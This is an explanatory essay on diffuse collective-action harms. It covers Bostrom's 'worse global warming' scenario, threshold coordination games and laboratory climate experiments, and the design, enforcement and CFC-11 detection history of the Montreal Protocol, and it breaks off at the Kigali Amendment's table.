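# Diffuse collective-action harms: the Montreal Protocol, the climate treaties and competition among AI developers

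## How small contributions from many actors add up to catastrophe

A diffuse harm is damage that is large in total but made of many contributions, each too small to matter alone. Global warming is the standard case. Cars, power stations and cleared fields are together changing the climate, though no single one changes it by a measurable amount. Refrigerants and spray-can propellants thinned the ozone layer in the same way. Hardly anyone who caused this damage intended it. People wanted cold food and cheap electricity, firms wanted to sell them, and most of the harm fell on others.

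Governments have tried to control such harms by treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 largely solved the ozone problem, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 have fallen short on climate change. Competition among AI developers may have a similar structure, since each company gains by moving quickly and the public shares the risk. Judging whether it does requires a fairly exact definition of that structure.

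### Bostrom's "worse global warming"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the catastrophic version of the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, so that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

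The semi-anarchic default condition, which roughly describes the present world, has three defining features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally. Second, global governance is limited, and there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

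Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. He deliberately set the threshold below extinction because he is concerned with whether the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government, and harm that leaves survivors could be.

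Many small acts can together meet this definition. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that the climate had turned out several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is, so that the world faced a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. In this scenario, which he calls "worse global warming", fossil fuels are also more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy is more expensive. The gases build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures shoot up, and no one can cool the planet artificially. He classes the scenario as a Type-2b vulnerability, a level of technology at which "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action" and the acts together devastate civilization. The scenario is modelled on actual global warming, but on Bostrom's account the physics and economics would have to be a good deal worse than they are for the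 result to count as devastation in his sense.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, by contrast, a few powerful actors can each devastate civilization and have incentives to act in ways that do so. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which neither superpower could protect its missiles from a surprise attack. Whichever side struck first would survive, so each would have reason to strike before the other. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that a handful of people with murderous motives is enough. In both Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities, the incentives work on normal people. Warming, for example, would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive a car chose to drive one.

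Even a small incentive can lead enough people to act in a way that causes a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a private act, open to almost everyone, that saves a person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world's population does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt that many people. If a campaign of moral persuasion doubled the temptation people could resist, from 1 percent of income to 2 percent, that would be a dramatic rise in altruism by any historical standard. Yet it would avert disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures. One emitter's caution alone would not change the outcome.

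Bostrom's remedies for other vulnerabilities include constant electronic surveillance of everybody, but for Type-2b he asks for less. Dangerous levels of emissions take years to build up, so a government can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not much matter if a few escape. He allows exceptions where some new technology might make harmful behaviour spread too fast for later punishment to work, such as a "runaway mob" that grows as it kills anyone who refuses to join. In the ordinary case the policing is feasible, but agreement among states is missing. Even a government that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly at home might prefer to let other governments bear the burden, so Bostrom proposes a global institution strong enough to compel every state to do its part. He also warns against waiting until the danger is plain before building one, because objections, holdouts and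 domestic opposition can delay an international agreement for decades.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected that Bostrom had looked for new advantages of stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers. He added that policy based on extreme and unlikely cases tends to be bad, and that nobody had shown him data in which small groups grow steadily more destructive. The objection about data applies to Type-1 but not to Type-2b, since a diffuse harm does not require anyone to become more dangerous. The objection about government is harder to dismiss, because Bostrom himself grants that a world authority could fall into the hands of a bad ideology and does not say whether the protection would be worth that risk.

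No authority can compel parties to join or obey a treaty on a diffuse harm, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it in its own interest to join and obey. A small numerical example shows why that is difficult and what can make it easier.

### A hundred states

Suppose there are 100 identical states. A state that restrains itself loses 10 units of welfare and gives every state, itself included, 1 unit. It ends up 9 units worse off than if it had done nothing, however many other states do the same. So no state restrains itself, and each ends with 0. If all 100 had restrained themselves, each would have received 100 units and lost 10, for a net gain of 90.

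Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. Each is tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any itself. A state that stays out while the other 99 act gets 99, but it would get only 90 by joining them. Smaller groups break up for the same reason. If only eleven states acted, each would be 1 better off than if none did, but each could gain another 9 by leaving.

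The example now adds a threshold that everybody knows, so each of the 100 states loses 200 unless at least 60 of them act. The table gives one state's payoff, depending on how many of the others act.

| Other states acting | No threshold: it acts | No threshold: it does not | Threshold of 60: it acts | Threshold of 60: it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0 | −209 | −200 |
| 58 | 49 | 58 | −151 | −142 |
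| 59 | 50 | 59 | 50 | −141 |
| 60 | 51 | 60 | 51 | 60 |
| 99 | 90 | 99 | 90 | 99 |

In every row of the columns without a threshold, a state does better by doing nothing. With the threshold, this reverses in the row for 59. If 59 others act, a state's own choice decides whether the loss occurs, and the state is 191 better off by acting. An outcome in which exactly 60 states act is therefore stable, because none of the 60 wants to leave and each of the 40 outsiders would be 9 worse off if it joined. The only other stable outcome is the one in which nobody acts, since a state acting alone would give up 10 and still suffer the loss.

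The problem has become a coordination game, in which each party wants to cooperate if enough others do, and not otherwise. This is a much better problem to have, because states now need confidence in one another rather than a willingness to act against their own interests, and talking can help build that confidence. But the threshold has not removed the free riders. The 60 states that act get 50 each while the 40 that don't get 60 each, so every state would like to be among the 40, and the states still have to settle who acts. States also have no incentive to go past 60, although each further state that acted would add 90 to the world's total.

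An actor's size also affects its incentive to cut emissions. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* uses the example of China and the United States. If the world cannot stay below a dangerous level of warming without cuts by the largest emitters, a large emitter that trusts enough of the others to cut has a selfish reason to cut too, because its own choice is decisive. A household's choice is never decisive, which is one reason why the parties to such agreements are states.

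### Testing the difference in the laboratory

People do not always behave as the arithmetic in this example suggests, so experimenters have had groups of volunteers play games with the same structure, using real money.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether individuals will contribute enough to reach a group target when all of them suffer if the group misses it. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group had to collect €120 by the end, an average of €20 each. If the group succeeded, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it failed, the players lost their remaining money with a probability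 of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

Most groups missed the target. Even at a 90 percent risk, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment that used the same game to study unequal wealth. But missing the target was plainly a collective mistake only at 90 percent. A player in a group where everyone pays a fair share keeps €20 for certain. In a group that pays nothing, a player can expect an average of €36 at a 10 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. Groups that failed at 10 percent were therefore making a sensible bet, and at 50 percent paying and gambling had the same expected payoff.

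In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) suspected that Milinski's experiment made cooperation look more like a matter of luck than it is, because its players could not talk to each other as negotiators can. They let their own players make non-binding proposals and pledges first, and they varied what the players knew. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and split them into 40 groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of the game.

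Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1.00 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, which ensured that nobody lost money overall. The instructions did not mention the climate. In one version of the game, players knew both the threshold of 150 and the loss of €15. In another, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In a third, they knew the loss, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A computerized spinning wheel picked the unknown values after the players had chosen.

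When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss: eight of the ten that knew everything, and all ten that were unsure only about the size of the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one person gave far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, no group bought enough chips to rule out the loss. Sixteen of the 20 bought so few that the loss was inevitable. The other four still faced at least an 80 percent chance of loss, and all four lost when they spun the wheel. Groups bought an average of about 151 and 156 chips in the two versions with a known threshold, and 77 and 80 in the two with an uncertain one.

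The game's payoffs explain much of this. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys none saves €6 but causes every player, including himself, to lose €15. When the threshold could be as high as 200, the group can be sure of avoiding the loss only if everyone buys all 20 chips. A player who then skips the ten expensive chips saves €10. He gives up €0.50 in benefits and raises the chance of the loss by ten percentage points, which costs him €1.50 on average, so he is €8 better off. The other players can gain by doing the same, and if they all do, the group has no protection left.

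Players who did not know the threshold also proposed higher group totals than the others (an average of about 167 chips against 150) and pledged slightly more. Most of them then gave less than they had pledged, 82 percent when only the threshold was uncertain and 75 percent when the loss was uncertain too. When the threshold was known, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had used high proposals to get others to contribute.

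*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) derives how much uncertainty about the threshold is enough to make cooperation break down. Let X be the loss to each player if the threshold is crossed, c the cost of the last unit of effort, and b the benefit of that unit to the player who makes it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width R, and everyone else is doing their share of the effort needed to be safe even at the top of that range. A player who withholds one unit saves c but gives up b and raises the chance of the loss by 1/R, which raises their expected loss by X/R. Cooperation therefore holds as long as X/R + b is at least c, which means R can be no larger than X/(c − b).

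In the chip game this comes to 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg ran the game with five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups of ten students for each.

| Range of possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
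| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break falls between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. At a width of 10, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas at 20 no group avoided it. The 2012 and 2014 papers may not be independent confirmations, though. Their results for the exact threshold and the widest range match group for group, which suggests that both papers used the same sessions. The new evidence in 2014 comes from the three ranges in between.

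The formula also applies to the hundred states, where X is 200, c is 10 and b is 1. The dividing line is a threshold range 200/9, or roughly 22 states, wide. If the threshold lies somewhere between 50 and 70, and 70 states have agreed to act, a state that dropped out would save 10. But it would also give up 1 and add five percentage points to the chance of losing 200, for a total expected loss of 11, so it stays in. If the range is instead 40 to 80, and 80 states have agreed to act, dropping out adds only two and a half points, worth 5, so a state would lose 6 to save 10. It leaves, the next state makes the same calculation, and the agreement collapses completely, even though the average threshold of 60 and the potential loss are the same in both cases.

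The theory predicts that uncertainty about where a catastrophe begins will undermine cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad it would be will do little harm, because states can act on the average severity.

### Replications and complications

Work at another laboratory supports the direction of this result but raises questions about its size. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play the ten-round game in groups of six, with pledges added. Each player had $40, and members of a group that missed its target lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Ten groups knew that the target was $120, while ten others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Nine of the ten groups that knew the target collected at least $120, compared with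 three of the ten that knew only the range.

The average sums, $119 and about $101, were closer than those success rates suggest, whereas uncertainty had cut contributions roughly in half in the chip game. The reason for failing may also have been different. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that the best total for a group facing the full range was about $107, since insuring against every possible target would have cost more than it was worth. Purely selfish players would have given about $11. The Australian groups facing uncertainty came close to the best total and still had a better than even chance of disaster. Those in Magdeburg fell far short of their common interest, and only their result shows free-riding.

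Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether better scientific information halfway through the game could help groups reach the target. After five rounds, some groups learned that the target lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The wider range made little difference. With the narrower range, contributions rose to about $124 on average, and seven of ten groups passed $120. With only ten groups in each condition, that improvement over the groups without a warning could be due to chance. Only two of the ten reached $132, the amount that would have made them safe, at a cost of $22 per player.

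A more recent experiment by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, described in the Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection*, found that even repeated damage did not reliably strengthen collective action in a ten-round climate game. This weakens the hope that visible damage will prompt action where forecasts cannot. Bostrom's point about slow accumulation gives that hope some support, since a harm that builds up over years leaves time to notice it.

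Communication has a better record, within limits. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software forced three "poor" players to pay the maximum for three rounds while three "rich" players paid nothing. Once players could choose for themselves, groups tended to stay in that pattern. When players could also make pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, and far more groups avoided the loss. But that game had a known threshold, and in the chip game pledges were mostly useless without a known threshold. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that messages among players encouraged those already inclined to contribute but didn't change the behaviour of the real free riders.

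### From students to states

Experiments in which student groups play for small sums can identify causes well because the experimenters control the rules. When behaviour differs sharply between games that are identical except for what players know about the threshold, that knowledge is very probably the cause. Comparisons of real treaties provide much weaker evidence of cause. The chip game also tested a specific prediction, that behaviour would change sharply somewhere near a width of 16, and the results were consistent with it.

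The levels of cooperation deserve less trust, and it would be rash to read "18 out of 20" as a forecast about governments. Players in the uncertain versions of the chip game gave much more than the zero that pure self-interest implies, which Barrett and Dannenberg attribute partly to the low cost of the first ten chips. Their finding that groups almost always avoid a known threshold also holds only if avoiding it costs little compared with the loss.

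Some differences between states and these players make cooperation easier, and others make it harder. States deal with each other for decades, so they can watch what others do and respond, which should make cooperation easier than it was for the Magdeburg students, who chose once. But the ten students were identical and each decided alone, while a government answers to voters, industries and ministries that disagree, and the people who would bear the burden of restraint are often not the ones who would gain from it. States are also very unequal in wealth and in how much damage they do. The students also knew the odds, because a wheel with marked ends showed them that every value in the range was equally likely. Nobody knows the equivalent odds for the ice sheets. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that experiments disagree on whether this matters, with some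 finding that groups do worse when they do not even know the probabilities and others finding no clear effect.

Barrett and Dannenberg thought their results matched the climate negotiations rather closely, since governments had agreed on a common goal and then pledged less than it required. The match is real, but it is weak evidence. Governments might pledge too little because of domestic lobbying, impatience or disbelief in the danger, and any of these would look the same from outside.

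Barrett and Dannenberg's practical suggestion, which depends less on the analogy, is that a treaty can impose a penalty when states cannot locate a natural threshold. In the hundred-state example, a state gains 9 in total by staying out, so it would join if the treaty's members could impose a penalty of 10 on outsiders. Exclusion would hurt enough only if the treaty had many members, so joining would be worthwhile only if enough other states joined. The treaty would therefore deliberately create another coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which used a ban on trade with states outside the treaty as such a penalty.

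## The Montreal Protocol: how it was agreed, how it works and how it handled cheating

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the first main target of the Montreal Protocol. Refrigerator makers adopted them because the alternatives could catch fire or poison people. Other firms then used them in air conditioning, foam and, above all, spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so it survives the reaction and can destroy more ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Researchers estimated in 1971 that losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

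### From spray cans to Montreal

The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s. Industry was slow to react to the warning, and an executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". But consumers quickly cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in all but essential products. American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent, at little cost.

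European governments did not follow because they thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense, and most of them settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. As American emissions fell, Europe became the dominant emitter.

American policy wavered too. In 1982, under Ronald Reagan, members of the US delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by 1982. A year later the US government reversed its position again and asked other countries to copy the aerosol ban. Since Americans had already stopped using the sprays, this would have cost the United States almost nothing. The talks remained deadlocked through 1984, and in March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework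 treaty for later agreements on ozone.

That same year, a paper reported that the ozone above Antarctica had declined by 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. The "ozone hole" drew wide public attention and changed the politics of the negotiations. In 1986 a group convened by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone. DuPont also changed its position that year, after making progress on substitutes. It still denied any imminent hazard, but it now supported an international freeze. The company also warned that a treaty with few members would push production into countries that hadn't joined. Economists use the term leakage for this movement of a restricted activity to places where it is not restricted. DuPont's reasons for changing sides remain in dispute.

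The Reagan administration was divided until its own economists found that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for strong action. When delegates from more than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987, the US government wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent, while the European Community wanted a freeze, with France, Italy and Britain the most cautious. The delegates settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998. The figure was a compromise, but it had some scientific support, because researchers expected little ozone depletion if every country made the cut.

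Only 24 countries and the European Community signed at the time. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, later described the protocol as a "start and strengthen" treaty, and much of its text is about strengthening it.

### What members count

The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the rules as governments first agreed them, and the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* includes changes up to 2018. Both versions limit the amounts of CFCs that countries make and trade, not the amounts that escape into the air. This makes enforcement much easier, because a government can watch a few chemical plants and its own ports but could never monitor every refrigerator.

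Each member calculates its consumption with a simple formula:

**consumption = production + imports − exports**

Before adding up the quantities, the member multiplies each one by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone a kilogram destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a potential of 1. The potential of CFC-113 is 0.8, and that of halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing chemical, is 10.

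Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 20 tonnes of CFC-12 (potential 1) and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-11. Its weighted production is 100 + (50 × 0.8) = 140 tonnes, and its consumption is 140 + 20 − 30 = 130 tonnes. The limits apply to the five main CFCs as a group, so the country can cut whichever is cheapest to give up.

Producing countries have to limit both production and consumption. Otherwise, a country could run its factories at full capacity and export the output if only consumption were limited, or close its factories and import as much as it liked if only production were. Producers could exceed their production limit by 10 percent of their 1986 output (15 percent after 1998) to supply developing countries or to take over another member's production. Members can also transfer production allowances to each other, as long as their combined production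 stays within their combined limits.

Members don't count chemicals they destroy by approved methods. The consolidated text also excludes feedstock, meaning chemicals used up entirely in making other chemicals. The 1987 definition did not exclude feedstock.

### Rules for outsiders, and when the treaty began

Article 4 restricts members' trade in listed goods with states that have not joined the treaty (non-parties). Members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing-country members could no longer export these chemicals to non-parties. The 1987 text still allowed other members to do so, but from that date they could not subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. If 10 of the 30 tonnes in the example went to a non-party, the country's consumption would be 140 tonnes rather than 130, and it would have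 to cut domestic use by 10 tonnes to make up the difference. The consolidated text instead bans all members from exporting the chemicals to non-parties.

The restrictions also cover finished goods. In 1991, members adopted a list of products they would no longer import from non-members because they contained the chemicals. The list included car air conditioners, refrigerators, aerosols and insulation boards. Members agreed to study whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. They also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-members and could not subsidize exports of equipment that would help non-members produce the chemicals.

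A country that had not signed the treaty could avoid the import bans by submitting data to prove that it already met its limits. The bans therefore penalized countries for exceeding the limits rather than for not signing.

Article 4 applies to states outside the treaty, though Sunstein describes its rules as sanctions on those who do not comply. It gives members no right to stop trading with a member that breaks its promises. The nearest thing to such a penalty is Article 4A in the consolidated text. If a member has taken all practicable steps but still cannot stop producing a chemical for its own use after the phase-out date, it must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed stocks of that chemical. A member also counts as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, a rule that became important as the list of chemicals grew.

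A government that ratified the treaty early took on no obligations until others responsible for most of the damage had also committed themselves. The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or regional organizations, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it by then. Otherwise it would take effect 90 days after ratifications met both conditions. This resembles the coordination game among a hundred states, except that the negotiators chose the threshold and could state it exactly. Enough states ratified in time for the treaty to take effect on the planned date.

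Governments that joined later had to accept immediately the obligations already in force for founding members, though developing countries had their own terms. The treaty allowed no reservations, so governments could not opt out of parts of it when they joined. A member could leave with one year's notice once it had been subject to the first limits for four years.

### Ten more years for developing countries, and a fund

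Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987, but their use was growing. If the treaty left them out, production could move there. But India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs, and saw no reason to accept the same terms as those countries.

Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person could delay each control measure by ten years. Its consumption could rise in the meantime, but not above that level. When the limits applied, the country would measure its cuts from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. The cap mattered because a baseline calculated from future consumption gives a government some reason to let consumption rise first.

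The 1987 text offered developing countries technical assistance and a promise to facilitate aid, but little money. Members created the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Sunstein puts the initial transfers at $400 million. Developed countries contribute according to the scale the UN uses to divide its own costs among members, and their contributions must be in addition to other aid. The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. If a refrigerator factory would have bought new machinery anyway, for example, only the additional cost of machinery that works without CFCs would qualify. Developing and developed countries have balanced representation on the committee that runs the Fund, and neither group can outvote the other.

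The consolidated text ties this money to compliance, which weakens donors' right to complain if they fail to pay. It states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the funding and technology they receive. A developing country can notify the secretariat that it has tried everything practicable and still can't comply because this support is inadequate. The other members must then consider the case at their next meeting, and they cannot begin non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime.

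### How members tighten the limits

Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote at one of their meetings to adjust the amounts and dates for chemicals already on its list. Most treaties change only when governments ratify a new text, which can take years and does not bind those that refuse. Under the Protocol, members must first try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough. The new limits bind all members six months after they receive formal notice, unless the decision provides otherwise. Governments that voted against the change must obey it or leave the treaty.

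The original rules required that majority to represent at least half of members' total consumption, which gave large users considerable power. The current rules instead require a majority among developing countries and another among the rest.

This table compares the limits on CFC consumption in developed countries under the two texts, as a percentage of each country's 1986 level.

| In force from | 1987 text | Consolidated text |
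|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 100% |
| July 1993 | 80% | 100% |
| January 1994 | 80% | 25% |
| January 1996 | 80% | 0% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 0% |

The later schedule was looser for six months in 1993 and far stricter after that. Members agreed to it in two steps. In London in 1990, they agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. By then the European Community was pushing for a firm timetable, and Imperial Chemical Industries was interested in selling substitutes. In Copenhagen in 1992, members brought the deadline forward to 1996. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) gives 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting, as the date the Copenhagen adjustments became binding on every member. Developing countries had until 2010 to eliminate CFCs.

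Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. The trade restrictions put pressure on the others to ratify. Members have amended the protocol five times and adjusted it six times, and the list of controlled chemicals has grown from eight to nearly 100.

Expert panels provide the evidence for these decisions. At least every four years, members have to reassess the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They appoint the panels at least a year before each reassessment, and the panels report within a year. Technical information matters as much as the science, because a government asked to give up a refrigerant needs to know what else will work and what it will cost.

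Members can also permit continued production where they agree that no adequate alternative exists. These exemptions cover "essential" uses of CFCs and "critical" uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries otherwise had to stop using by 2005. All the members decide together, so no government can grant itself an exemption. But methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipment doesn't count towards the limits, so members don't have to approve it.

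Such exceptions probably made stricter deadlines easier to accept. A government can agree to a total ban more readily if it knows it can ask to keep a medical product that has no known substitute. But an exemption can outlast the need for it. Its users can also release more of the chemical than anyone expected, as happened under the feedstock exclusion.

### Reports and breaches

Every member must report its production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals within nine months of the end of each year. Governments must also license trade in them, which gives them records to compare when one country's reported exports do not match another's reported imports. The secretariat tracks which countries have set up licensing systems and passes the list to an Implementation Committee, which can make recommendations to the members as a group.

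The 1987 text set no penalties for members that broke its rules. In Article 8, a single sentence, governments promised to approve at their first meeting a procedure for determining non-compliance and dealing with those responsible. This let them agree on the cuts before agreeing on what should happen to a government that missed them.

Since governments supply most of the data, the system works best when a government that fails to comply is open about it. A government that lacks money or expertise can say so and ask for help. But secret CFC production doesn't appear in any official figures, and the government of the country where it happens may not know about it.

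### How scientists caught the CFC-11 producers

Measurements of the air provide a record separate from governments' reports. CFC-11, a common foam-blowing agent before the ban, still accounted for a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere in the 2010s. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so the remaining emissions should have come from the "bank", the CFC-11 trapped in old foam and equipment. The bank held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008 and leaks out over decades. As it emptied, the concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

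*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) analysed measurements from remote stations around the world. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 1.0 part per trillion a year in 2015–2017.

A slower decline could mean that someone was emitting more CFC-11 or that the stratosphere was destroying less of it. Other measurements helped to distinguish between these explanations. Most CFC-11 enters the air in the Northern Hemisphere and takes time to spread south, so new emissions widen the difference in concentration between the hemispheres. That difference grew by 50 percent after 2012. Also after 2012, autumn readings of CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases that come largely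 from eastern Asia, which had already been rising and falling together for years.

Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions were 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. When they added realistic winds and stratospheric conditions, they found that the simple model might have overestimated the increase by as much as half. But emissions must have risen to some extent, because simulations with constant emissions could not reproduce the slowdown or the growing difference between the hemispheres.

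Montzka and colleagues then considered whether the gas could have come from legal sources. If governments' production figures were correct, the share of the bank escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, which they thought improbable. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in developed countries, where builders had used most of the foam, but American emissions were falling. Accidental production during the manufacture of other chemicals seemed too small to explain the extra gas. They concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

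Remote stations can measure global totals well but can't easily locate factories. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both had recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team used computer models and weather data to trace the air's path, as its members describe in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

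Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was 40 to 60 percent of the estimated global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. If the true increase was closer to the low end of Montzka and colleagues' estimated range, eastern China could account for nearly all of it. Otherwise, a substantial part came from places that researchers could not identify from any station's data. The Conversation (2019) noted that the work revealed shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions.

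The measurements could not identify the industry responsible either, but reporting on the ground provided evidence. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* recounts that the Environmental Investigation Agency (a campaign group) and the *New York Times* had described Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11 after the ban. Chinese authorities identified and closed some illegal production facilities.

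Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), which uses measurements from the same two stations, reports that eastern China was releasing about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, less than the roughly 7,200 tonnes a year it had released before the increase.

The treaty system deserves some credit for this, although it is hard to say how much. The ban made the production illegal, and scientists could prove the breach without any government's permission. But the increase had lasted about five years by the time Montzka and colleagues published their findings. The members also had no ready-made penalty to impose, because the Article 4 trade bans did not apply to China, which was a member. The closures and the fall in emissions followed international attention, so embarrassment and Chinese enforcement are the most likely explanations,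 but the measurements can't show how much each contributed.

The increase was also modest, since an extra 13,000 tonnes a year is less than 4 percent of the roughly 350,000 tonnes the world emitted annually in the late 1980s. Rigby told Inside Climate News, in *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*, that the increase could not undo the recovery of the ozone layer but could delay it if the emissions continued. Some of the damage may come later, because any new foam made with CFC-11 will leak for decades.

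### The Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do none because they contain no chlorine. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, warms the climate 1,430 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. HFC-23, a by-product of making other refrigerants, warms it 14,800 times as much.

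In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed amending the Montreal Protocol to control HFCs. Legal experts at the UN climate convention objected because the convention already covered HFC emissions through voluntary measures. Supporters replied that the two treaties could work together, with the Protocol limiting production and the convention dealing with emissions. The Protocol's members adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

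The Kigali Amendment sets four schedules for cutting HFCs. Each country measures its HFC use by warming effect. Its baseline is its average use in certain years plus an allowance for the HCFCs it still had to replace.

| Group | Years for average HFC use | First limit | Intermediate limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
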